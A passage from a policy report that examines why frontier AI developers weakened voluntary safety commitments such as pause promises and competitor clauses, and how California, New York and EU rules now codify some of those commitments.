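Political changes are rarer, and the timing of two of the clauses fits them well. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added theirs within three months of Trump's order. Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected companies to face less federal pressure and give safety lower priority. But Anthropic added its clause before the election, and the Seoul commitments, which had set a February 2025 deadline, explain much of the cluster of new frameworks that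 month.

Comparing companies by their exposure to competition gives a slightly better test. Google earns most of its money from advertising, whereas Anthropic depends almost entirely on selling AI. If competition was the main reason companies loosened their commitments, Anthropic should have been under more pressure to do so. It was the first of the four to adopt a broad competitor clause and the most open about dropping its promise to pause, while Google DeepMind narrowed its clause. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic had also made some of the most specific promises and so had more to drop.

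The other explanations from the start of this report fit these cases less well. Cost cutting is unlikely because these companies were spending more on AI every year. New ownership is also unlikely, since Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the other four companies didn't change hands. Legal caution may have mattered more. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after California's law took effect, though it did not give legal caution as a reason. Companies had also trimmed their promises under the EU disinformation code before audits began.

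The restraint in late 2026 is difficult to explain by competition alone, since rivals were as close as ever. It fits the argument that companies promise more when a law looks likely enough to worry them. It also fits a real change of mind after a serious breach, and both could easily have contributed.

Companies rarely blame competition directly. None of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined cites lost business as a reason for its clause. Anthropic is the exception in 2026, though it also cites the absence of regulation. Semafor notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. On their account, competition and weak regulation are compatible explanations, because a law that bound every company would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. That is plausible, but it is also a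 convenient view for a company that has just dropped a promise.

### Which promises are now law

California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the US states passed modest laws that mirrored what companies already did, while stricter proposals failed. The voluntary frameworks therefore helped shape the law, even as companies weakened parts of them.

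In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for the risks they will accept. This resembles the Seoul promise, though the code is backed by law. But Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether a signatory may still judge its safety risks by comparison with a competitor's model.

The law has also brought back a requirement that OpenAI had dropped. In April 2025, the company made its tests for large-scale disinformation optional, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties, now requires it to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

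Anthropic likewise keeps its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. This makes it easier to distinguish what each company must do from what it only intends to do. However, a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may have no legal force, and a promise to pause when rivals do not is the kind most likely to remain only in that document.
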